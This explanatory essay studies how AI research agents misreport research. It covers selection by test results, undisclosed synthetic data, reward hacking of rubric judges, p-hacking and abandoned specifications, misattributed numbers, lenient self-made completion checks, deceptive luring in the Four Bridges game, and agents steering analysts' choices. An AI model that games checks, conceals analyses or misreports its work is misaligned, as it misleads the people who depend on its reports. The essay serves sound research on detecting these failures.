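To find out what the selection step responds to, Luo and colleagues invented a task that no model could have memorised. A program must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. They ran 20 projects with The AI Scientist-v2 and 20 with Agent Laboratory, another open-source research system. From each project they took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training data, validation data (which researchers use to choose between methods) and test data. They then made a second version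 of each set with the test scores reversed, so that the best experiment on training and validation data had the worst test score. The selection step chose from each set ten times, giving 200 choices per version for each system.

| Rank on training and validation data | AI Scientist-v2, test scores agree | AI Scientist-v2, test scores reversed | Agent Laboratory, test scores agree | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed |
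|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 0.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

A selection step that ignored test scores would choose the top-ranked experiment equally often in both versions. The AI Scientist-v2 instead switched to the experiment with the best test score about half the time. Agent Laboratory, which scores each experiment separately, shifted less.

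The opposite ordering of validation and test results is artificial. With the 10,000 test examples that Luo and colleagues used, chance would rarely move a score by more than a percentage point, so a careful researcher who saw this ordering would suspect a bug. The selection step still had to choose one of the five. Choosing by test score is also a reasonable way to find a good method, since test data are as informative as validation data. The harm comes from reporting the winning test score as if it had not been used for selection.

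Luo and colleagues also checked for a more serious fault, looking at test data during training, and found it in neither system. They had secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, which should have limited accuracy to about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist-v2 still reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.5% in a fourth. In these four runs and one other, it had used only part of the data or generated its own, and its papers sometimes left this out. The generated data probably had no flipped labels, which would explain the perfect scores. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it.

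Luo and colleagues suspect that The AI Scientist-v2's internal feedback favours quick solutions with high scores, but they didn't test this. According to its logs, Agent Laboratory used synthetic data for a more ordinary reason, to speed up training or prototyping.

Other results suggest that the systems do not generally favor flattering numbers. Luo and colleagues offered them two equally valid accuracy measures and added noise that lowered one. In all ten runs where the noise affected shapes and the lowered measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure, seemingly because it was listed first. When The AI Scientist-v2 could see the best previous scores, the share of datasets it chose from the easiest group rose from 18% to 47%. But high previous scores are harder to beat, so this choice would not obviously help it claim an improvement. It looks more like an attraction to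 high numbers than a plan to produce a positive finding.

The news coverage was harsher than the preprint. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports a talk in which Shah said that the two systems fabricated results when experiments went badly and reported only the best outcome of repeated experiments. The preprint documents undisclosed synthetic datasets and a selection step that favours high test scores. Inventing a dataset and running a real experiment on it is misleading, but differs from inventing the result. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told reporters that the core findings deserved to be taken seriously and that such systems already carry warnings about human oversight.

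Agents also select results when no pipeline does it for them. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), agents in a case study by Owen submitted the best of many near-identical training runs for each dataset and barely mentioned the selection, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of it.

### Training on a reviewer's score

An automated reviewer that reads only the finished paper is unlikely to penalise this kind of selection. For each of four faults, Luo and colleagues gave a Gemini model 200 projects, half of which had the fault. When the model read only the paper, it caught 32% of the projects with selection by test results and wrongly flagged 25% of the clean ones. When it also had the logs and code, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 27%. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals to require the full record of any research that an AI system carries out.

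Using a reviewer's score as a training reward changes the model itself, whereas using the score to pick the best draft does not. In rubric-based training, a language model scores each answer against a written list of criteria, so developers can train on tasks that have no answer key and can't be checked automatically. Developers already use rubrics to train models for scientific assistance, according to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026).

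Such a judge may also reward features that have nothing to do with quality. To study this, Wang and colleagues planted a known bias in the reward:

biased score = clean score + 0.5 × *b*,

where *b* is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The feature was certain words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B separately with each feature on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight settings, the biased score kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. In the other two, the model never began to exploit the feature, perhaps because it rarely produced it by chance.

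The trained models were also worse on separate tests of the same skills than a model trained with the clean judge.

| Training | Score after instruction training | Score after health training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean judge | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Training with a bonus for self-praise left the model worse than it was at the start. Wang and colleagues also found that exploits appeared earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to occur in good answers. On the instruction tasks, the model started exploiting the bonus for certain words at about step 116 and the bonus for self-praise at about step 478.

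If the same pattern holds for research papers, a reviewer's preference for positive findings would be easy to learn. Clear positive results probably appear more often in competent papers than in bad ones, and a claim of significance takes no special skill to write. Wang and colleagues did not test this. They planted the biases themselves, and the bonus alone equalled the clean score they used as the mark of a successful answer. Their experiment shows how a biased judge can corrupt training, but not whether the judges that developers use for scientific writing prefer positive findings.

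### Cunningham's 651 economics papers

A large collection of automated papers should show whether these incentives lead to p-hacking in practice. In 2026 Scott Cunningham, an applied microeconomist, examined 651 papers from the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project, which *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) describes as an open platform for papers generated by research agents. According to Cunningham's introduction in Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*, the papers estimate the effects of policies using real data, and agents wrote them without human guidance. He had an OpenAI model classify the methods and presentation of all 651.

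Cunningham's post also made a headline claim about p-hacking, but he later retracted it because the result was a rounding artefact, according to the summary in Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*. The collection's test statistics therefore provide no reliable evidence either way on whether the agents p-hacked.

Rounding can produce a false sign of p-hacking. Suppose a table reports an estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01. The t-statistic calculated from these figures is exactly 2, just above the 1.96 needed for significance. But the unrounded estimate could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.025 and the standard error anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, so the true t-statistic could be anywhere from 1 to 5. Many small estimates rounded this way would create a cluster of t-statistics at 2, which would look as if researchers had adjusted their analyses to reach significance.

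A correct distribution with no such pile would not rule out p-hacking by the agents. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, points out that p-hacking causes results to bunch just below 0.05 only when it is slow, meaning that each new attempt changes the p-value a little. When each attempt gives a very different p-value, the first significant one could fall anywhere below 0.05. In the blog's simulated example, both kinds of p-hacking raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 30%, but only the slow kind produces bunching. If an agent fit a hundred specifications and reported the one with the smallest p-value, its p-hacking would be even harder to detect this way, because the smallest of a hundred independent p-values on null data is typically about 0.007.

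In another experiment summarised in Personal Learnings, Cunningham gave minimum-wage data to 300 Claude agents and primed some of them to expect job losses. The primed agents tended to switch to a simpler regression, extend the period to include federal wage rises, and replace a yes-or-no measure of the policy with a continuous one. These changes made the estimates more negative and the reports more confident. The logs showed agents abandoning specifications whose results contradicted the expected direction, which a referee reading the paper would never see.

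Because of the priming, this tests compliance, and the 651 papers were written without such a prompt. In a later post reproduced by Personal Learnings, Cunningham describes the project's agents as cautious in their writing and honest about their findings. This is one reader's impression, but it suggests a system can imitate published economics papers without overclaiming.

### A literature short of null results

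Publication bias can also reach an AI analyst through the text it learns from. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, measures how far the literature overstates success with a "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses reported as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. Using mostly assumed inputs, Chauhan estimates that research systems can amplify this distortion by a factor of 2.18.

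| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology studies that replicated | about 36% of 100 | Measured |
| Landmark cancer studies that one team reproduced | 11 of 53 | Measured |
| Psychology hypotheses presented as successful | 92% | Assumed for the calculation |
| Null result gap in psychology | 0.56 | The assumed 92% minus the measured 36% |
| Null result gap in drug discovery | 0.60 | Rough estimate |
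| Null result gap in cancer biology | 0.35 | Rough estimate |
| Multipliers for retrieval, writing and evaluation | 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 | Chosen with related studies in mind |
| Total amplification | 2.18 | Product of the three multipliers |

The three multipliers represent biases at different steps of a research system. A search for papers finds more positive results than null ones, a language model turns mixed evidence into a confident story, and an automated judge scores fluent and novel claims higher. Related studies support the direction of each bias. One found that researchers were 40 percentage points more likely to publish strong results than null ones. Chauhan declines to convert that figure into the 1.4 multiplier and treats all three multipliers as first-order estimates.

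Chauhan notes that more cautious multipliers still give an amplification of 1.52, or 1.33 at the lowest setting. This adds little support, because the definition requires each multiplier to be at least 1. Their product therefore can't fall below 1, even for a system that reduces the bias, as one that searched databases of failed trials might. Nobody has measured the multipliers in a working system. The gap also counts every failed replication as evidence against the original hypothesis, but some replications fail because they are too small.

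A biased literature could still mislead an analyst that searches and reports in good faith, by giving it the wrong starting belief. Suppose an agent concludes from its reading that 92% of hypotheses succeed. It runs one planned test with 80% power on the economist's wage data and finds nothing significant. If the 92% figure were right, there would still be a 71% chance that the course worked, so it would make sense to try another specification. If the agent then ran twenty more independent tests and the best one was significant, the chance would rise only to about 79%, because luck alone produces such a result 64% of the time. But if only one in ten such hypotheses is true, as in the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the same results would mean only about a 4% chance that the course worked.

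Liu's experiment suggests that current agents do not expect hypotheses to succeed as often as the literature might teach them to. The commercial agents declined to claim success on most null datasets, and an agent that expected 92% of hypotheses to succeed should have declined far less often. Predicting investment returns may be a special case, though, because the literature on it includes many warnings about failed forecasts.

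The bias could grow if AI-written papers enter the literature that later models learn from. Chauhan compares this with model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose the rarer parts of the original data, which here would be null results and failed replications. It would also complete the parallel with Smaldino and McElreath's laboratories, since later models would learn their methods from the papers that survived selection.

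### Treating 0.05 as a dividing line

Models reproduce the literature's habits as well as its conclusions. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, tested whether ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude treat a p-value of 0.05 as a line between an effect and no effect. Researchers often make this mistake, and statisticians make it less often.

McShane and colleagues changed only the p-value between versions of each question, using 0.049 and 0.051 among others. One question described a study of terminal cancer patients in which one group lived 8.2 months on average after diagnosis and the other lived 7.5, and asked which group had lived longer on average. The p-value is irrelevant to the answer, because 8.2 is greater than 7.5. Another question reported that 52% of patients recovered on one drug and 44% on another, and asked which drug would give a new patient a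 better chance of recovery.

With no earlier studies, the probability that the first drug is better is about one minus half the p-value. That is 97.55% at p = 0.049 and 97.45% at p = 0.051, so the answer should not change. But the models' answers shifted at 0.05, and also at 0.10, another common threshold. Quoting the American Statistical Association's principles in the prompt did not help and may have made things worse. Larger and newer models were not consistently better, but the study dates from early 2025, so all the models it tested are now old.

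This correction failed, whereas Liu's sharply reduced false claims by telling agents to apply a 5% threshold. It may be easier to get models to apply a convention that is common in their training text than to get them to abandon it. Models pick up other human habits in the same way. Personal Learnings reports that when Cunningham asked GPT-4o mini to rate speeches from −100 to 100, all 285,376 scores were multiples of 25. People also bunch their answers at round numbers on such scales.

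These findings support imitation as an alternative explanation to reward. The questions in McShane and colleagues' study involved no search, and the models received no score for a positive answer. Approval training could have contributed, since human raters often make the same mistake about p-values and might prefer answers that share it. But a reward for positive findings explains the pattern poorly, because the models typically erred by denying an obvious difference when p was above 0.05.

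## What significance-seeking implies about the honesty of research agents

A model that denies an obvious difference because p is 0.051 has made a mistake, but few people would call it a liar. An agent that searches twenty specifications and reports one is harder to judge. It may state something false, mislead readers with true statements that leave out important facts, or sincerely present a weak result as a strong one. These failures need different remedies, and some are better evidence than others that the agent would mislead people about other things.

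### Three agents with the same false conclusion

Suppose three agents analyse the shuffled wage survey and all conclude that the course raised wages. The first runs twenty specifications and reports only the one with p = 0.03. The second runs the same twenty, lists them all, and still claims an effect. The third runs a single regression, in which the p-value is 0.30 for the course and 0.03 for age, and mistakenly copies the age figure as the result for the course.

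| Agent | False statement about its work | Misleading omission | Weak result presented as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides nineteen specifications | No, unless it describes the test as planned | Yes | Yes |
| Discloses all twenty and claims an effect | No | No | Yes |
| Copies the p-value from the wrong row | Yes | No | Yes |

Liu's figures for null data can't distinguish the three agents, because a false-positive rate counts them all the same way. The economist could correct two of the reports herself. With the full list of specifications, she can compare the smallest p-value with the corrected threshold of 0.0025 and reject the claim. If she reruns the single regression, she will get a p-value of 0.30. But rerunning the one specification reported from a hidden search gives 0.03 again, so a reader who only reproduces the reported result won't find the omission.

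The table doesn't show which agents are sincere. One agent may leave out nineteen specifications because it treats them as scratch work, while another may list all twenty and claim an effect despite having calculated a corrected p-value of 0.46. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) classifies failures by both the research stage where they appear and their underlying cause, since failures at one stage can have several causes. It places fabricated metrics in the analysis stage and overclaiming with concealed negative results in the writing stage.

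Disclosure can also be accurate but incomplete. In one analysis in *Inference after coding agents*, Claude declined to lead with its most striking result because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". That is a good reason, and it told the reader about the 30 looks. But when the researchers had agents repeat the task, the agents were at least 2 and up to 12.6 times as likely to choose a given measure of employment or set of fixed effects when it happened to give the most significant result. An agent that explained such a choice on purely economic grounds could be giving a false account of its search, with nothing in its notes to contradict it.

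### Whether dishonesty needs a belief

In ordinary usage, a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false and wants someone else to believe. By this standard, the agent that copied the wrong row did not lie, and the agent that hid nineteen specifications was dishonest only if it knew they undermined its claim. *Beyond fabrication* cites Ren and colleagues (2025), who measure honesty in this sense (whether a model states what it believes) separately from accuracy.

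It is hard to know what an agent believed. Claude Code corrected its finding for multiple tests as soon as Kucharski asked, but this doesn't show that it thought the finding was noise when it first reported it. Reading the model's reasoning helps only partly, because earlier studies cited in *Beyond fabrication* found that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* adds that the beliefs guiding an agent's choices are rarely recorded. An agent that keeps analysing until the evidence fits its prior belief might report a conclusion it fully believes.

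The alternative is to ignore what the agent believes and look at how its reports affect readers. If high scores in training reinforced reports that leave readers with false beliefs, the agent is dishonest in the sense that matters to its users. This standard fits reward hacking, which also requires no intent, and researchers can apply it using only logs and error rates.

The behavioural standard also seems to count too much as dishonest. Imagine a company that keeps making whichever bathroom scale sells best and ends up with one that reads two kilos low. The scale misleads customers because low readings increased sales, but nobody would call it dishonest. A defender of the standard could reply that the scale gives the same reading whether or not the customer has a second scale to check it against, while an agent might adjust its report to what the reader can check.

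A researcher could test whether an agent is concealing results without access to its beliefs. The researcher would give the agent the same null dataset twice, telling it once that the reader will see the full log and once that the reader will see only the report. If the agent omits the nineteen specifications from the report only when the log is private, concealment is a better explanation than carelessness. If it omits them both times, it probably has a poor idea of what a report should contain.

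Whether an agent believes its claims matters for predicting what it will do next. A careless agent should make fewer false claims when it gets a better checklist, whereas an agent that conceals on purpose might learn to satisfy the checklist. According to *RIDAR* (2026), which proposes a way to detect and interrupt misconduct by research agents, Eulig (2026) found that agents may defend claims that their own data contradict. Defending such claims is more worrying than Claude Code's quick retraction, though an agent can defend a bad claim sincerely, as people do.

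Experiments can avoid the problem by telling the agent the truth. In the multi-agent game *Four Bridges* (2026), only one agent knows which room is deadly. That agent behaved deceptively in 6% of runs with GPT-5.6 Terra and in every run with Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. Opus and Fable mostly proposed the deadly room to another agent, while Grok mostly stayed silent or endorsed a plan that put somebody in the room.

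In this game, luring corresponds to false statement and withholding to omission, and the two did similar harm. At least one uninformed agent entered the deadly room in 94% of runs, and the rate was similar whether the informed agent lured others, withheld what it knew, or steered them away without explaining why. The outcome differed only when it disclosed the danger. The game is poor evidence of how a model behaves at work, because a capable player may treat bluffing as part of the rules, but it does show that these models can mislead others about a fact they know.

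Silence is not always dishonest, though. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents acted for employees who were competing for tasks, and one agent's only honest argument was confidential. It kept its employee's claim to a task, posted nothing to her colleagues and told her it "wasn't going to disclose it or invent a fake justification". The agent didn't owe her colleagues an explanation, and it was fully open with the employee it worked for. The economist is in that employee's position, so an agent that doesn't tell her about nineteen specifications is withholding them from the person it works for.

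### How faithfully agents describe their research

Agents' research papers provide much more evidence of false statements than of deliberate omissions. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for research directions that nobody had yet published, and turned these into 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine agents each received the original paper with its code and data, and a description of the follow-up and the conditions it had to meet. Each agent submitted a new paper with its code and logs. The instructions included rules of conduct, one of which was that every number must trace to an entry in the logs.

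Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed.

| Fault found in the submission | Submissions with the fault (of 135) |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that was not completed | 68 |
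| Development used data reserved for the final test | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions mislead | 21 |
| The paper misreports the results of the baseline method | 15 |
| The code contains fixed results presented as computed | 2 |

The check is strict because a paper fails if it breaks any one of its roughly 18 criteria. An agent that broke each criterion independently 5% of the time would fail on about 60% of its papers. But strictness can't explain why six agents never passed, because none of their papers met even 90% of the criteria.

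Not all of the 114 failures were deceptions. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned experiments on four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. Fable then built a completion check from the program's list instead of the original plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never been scheduled. Fable's report was false, but its own check had confirmed it. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the agents' working records and found lenient checks of this kind in 58.

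GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, acknowledged that its method had missed a target for sample efficiency and did worse on all three materials used to test transfer, then wrote the paper around those results. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure to go back and improve the method. But reporting the results was honest, and the economist would want the same from an agent that found no effect. A developer who trained agents only on whether a paper met the scientist's targets would reward this agent less for admitting the shortfall.

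Lee and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra grade every paper, including its own. *Beyond fabrication* regraded 30 submissions with Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 12 where Astra had passed 6, so the number 114 depends considerably on the grader. The two graders agreed on 22 of the 30, and both found OpenAI's agents the most faithful, which means the ranking doesn't look like favouritism.

MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of machine-learning research by Chen and colleagues, reported fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of the coding-agent tasks examined. The similar 84% failure rate for Lee and colleagues' agents isn't evidence that agents have failed to improve, because the agents, tasks and standards all differ, and "invalidated" covers much more than fabrication.

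### Real numbers from the wrong run

A number without support in the logs may be invented or may belong to another experiment. *Beyond fabrication* tried to distinguish these cases by labelling 256 numbers from 18 of Lee and colleagues' submissions. Of the 211 that reported actual results, 158 could be traced to the experiment the submission described, 47 appeared in the agent's files only for something else, and 6 did not appear at all. After weighting to represent all the numbers in the submissions, misattributed numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones.

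One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another attributed the baseline's fidelity of 0.9992 to its proposed method, and others reported a single run's result as the average of three. Like copying a p-value from the wrong row, these mistakes produce false statements whether or not anybody intended them.

The 81% is weaker evidence against invention than it appears. The files contain thousands of numbers, so an invented figure can match one by coincidence. When the researchers slightly altered reported values to test their automatic checker, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files, or 72% with raw bulk data excluded. A batch of entirely made-up numbers would therefore show a similar split between "wrong source" and "not found". The individual cases are more convincing than the total. A standard deviation from a closely related experiment is probably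 a mix-up, but one paper's multiplier of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, which could easily be chance. The six numbers that did not appear in the files were not necessarily invented, because an agent may have calculated a figure and never saved it.

The labels also don't record whether the errors favored the agent's own method. Innocent copying errors should help and hurt it about equally often, while errors from significance-seeking should mostly help it. Comparing each of the 47 misattributed numbers with the correct one could test this. Only 5% of cases failed the criterion on selective reporting, the closest match to p-hacking, compared with 52% for agreement between paper and code. However, graders may miss selective reporting more easily than a mismatch between paper and code.

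A good record on the main results can hide weaker reporting elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 failed only 14% of the criteria on whether numbers could be traced, but those criteria cover only about two or three items per paper. An automatic checker examined far more of Opus's numbers and could confirm the source of only 14%, against 76% for GPT-6 Astra. The checker misses about two thirds of traceable numbers, so the unconfirmed numbers are not necessarily wrong. *Beyond fabrication* hypothesizes that Opus reports its headline numbers accurately and its other numbers less traceably.

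Papers written by humans have errors too. A program called statcheck recalculated about 250,000 p-values in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers. OpenAI acknowledges AI fabrication in its own documentation but gives no rate to compare with the human one.

### Honest arguments for a coin flip

An agent can change a conclusion without making a false statement or reporting a wrong number. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 practitioners of causal inference, the estimation of cause and effect from data, each worked with Claude Code. They assessed a fictional advice programme for farms and recommended whether to extend it. They had to decide how to measure productivity, how to compare farms, which farms to cover and how to weight them, and each decision had two defensible options.

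For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, could not distort the data, and had to change its position if the evidence went against it. The analysts did not know it had an assigned preference. They chose its option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives rates for individual decisions ranging from 81% for which farms to cover to 92% for how to measure productivity.

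According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, analysts who had expressed a preference before the agent argued its case switched 60% of the time when it argued for the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's points in justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Slightly more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

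Every argument the agent made could be accurate because the options were all reasonable. But if the agent gives reasons for only one option, an analyst who forms her view during the work may never hear the best case for the others. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes the same kind of influence in a financial decision task, where an AI was assigned a ranking in advance and argued for it by comparing selectively and framing the criteria. Users' rankings moved towards the AI's, but their opinion of the AI did not change, so asking users whether they trust an agent is a poor way to find out whether it influenced them.

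Suppose each of the four decisions moves the estimated productivity gain 0.4 points up or down from 3.5%. If an agent always argues for the option with the larger gain, and analysts follow it 86% of the time, the average estimate rises by 4 × 0.4 × (0.86 − 0.14), or about 1.15 points, to 4.65%. If it always argues for the smaller gain, the estimate falls to 2.35%. The programme's threshold for extension was a gain of 3% to 4%, so the agent's preference would determine whether the programme was extended, even if the agent said nothing false.

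Separate coin flips often sent the four decisions in opposite directions, so the trial did not test a push in one direction. The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. By then the analysts had a numerical estimate and a threshold, which left less room for argument. When the agent favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended that, against 36% when it did not. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this difference was significant in an unadjusted one-sided test (p = 0.037) but not in the main model (p = 0.069). Making the unadjusted figure the headline would be p-hacking, but the paper's abstract leads with the 86%, which is not in doubt.

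TecnoAndroid objects that following a sound argument for a defensible option does not mean giving up one's judgement. That is fair to each analyst, but it leaves a problem for readers of the finished report, because two experts could reach different recommendations from the same data because of a coin flip, and most experts would not mention the agent. Everyday influence may be smaller, since Herdağdelen and colleagues deliberately made the agent's preferences strong to measure their effect.

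Any judgment of the agents' honesty should also consider their benefits. Three of the 50 analysts who used an agent made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without one. The groups are not comparable, because those who worked alone had less experience. Still, an agent's advice can steer a decision and also improve the rest of the analysis.

### From p-hacking to general dishonesty

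To infer from an agent's p-hacking that it would also mislead its users about matters far more serious than wages, one must assume three things: that training taught the agent to mislead, that what it learned is a broad disposition, and that the disposition appears when more is at stake. The evidence for these assumptions is uneven, and there is least evidence for the third.

Everything a model does is learned in some sense, so the premise has to mean that training rewarded misleading reports. Claude Opus 5 met 59.5% of Lee and colleagues' integrity criteria and Opus 5.5 met 90.4%, which suggests that developers can influence honesty. But the improvement could also come from a more capable model making fewer record-keeping mistakes. Liu's 5% sentence is stronger evidence, because it showed that his agents did not lack the ability. But the training experiment is still missing, and without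 it, imitation or a tendency to please explains their lenient default as well as a learned reward does.

Evidence for a broad disposition toward dishonesty is mixed. Training experiments have found that learned hacks spread to other tasks in some models and hardly at all in others. Opus 5 and Fable 5, which deceived in every run of *Four Bridges*, also failed the integrity check on all 15 of their papers. Two models are too few to show a connection, particularly since four other agents failed the check on every paper. In a loose counterexample, GPT-5.6 Terra was the least deceptive model in the game, while its successor, GPT-6.1 Terra, made the most false claims on Liu's null data.

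The pattern of faults in Lee and colleagues' papers counts against a general readiness to cheat. Only two submissions presented fixed results as computed, although that is a simple way to produce a good paper. Most broke the rule that numbers must trace to the logs, which takes careful bookkeeping over hours of work, while the rule against faking results only requires agents to refrain from something. Negligence explains this pattern better than an intent to deceive, since a deceptive agent would have had little reason to leave the contradicting logs in the folder. The refusals that Asher and colleagues recorded are also evidence against a general readiness to cheat.

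Omission can still be harmful. An agent that avoids stating falsehoods could learn that readers never ask about the specifications it left out, and it could then start leaving things out of any report that nobody checks.

*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* tested agents on medicine, elections and geopolitical forecasting, where errors matter, and found motivated reasoning in particular settings. The ordinary agents had no assigned persona, so the motive came from the model's own beliefs. But the stakes were not real, because an agent analysing a test dataset about elections does not affect a real election. The deaths in *Four Bridges* were also fictional.

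The pressure to produce a result may matter more than the stakes. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) argues that integrity failures arise when an agent can't complete a task honestly and must either admit failure or fabricate a result, rather than from instructions to cheat. The economist's shuffled survey puts an agent in this position if her request assumes that the course worked. An agent can face the same choice in a trivial task as easily as in an important one.

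High stakes also tend to bring more scrutiny. A regulator may demand a drug trial's full analysis plan, but few people will read the logs behind an inexpensive exploratory paper. *SciIntegrity-Bench* describes FARS, an automated system that completed 100 papers in 228 hours without human intervention, at an average cost of $1,040. That is about one paper every 2.3 hours, faster than a careful reviewer could check the code. To find out whether stakes or scrutiny drives misreporting, researchers could label the same null dataset as a classroom exercise or a drug trial, and separately vary whether anyone will read the log. They could then count how many specifications each report leaves out.
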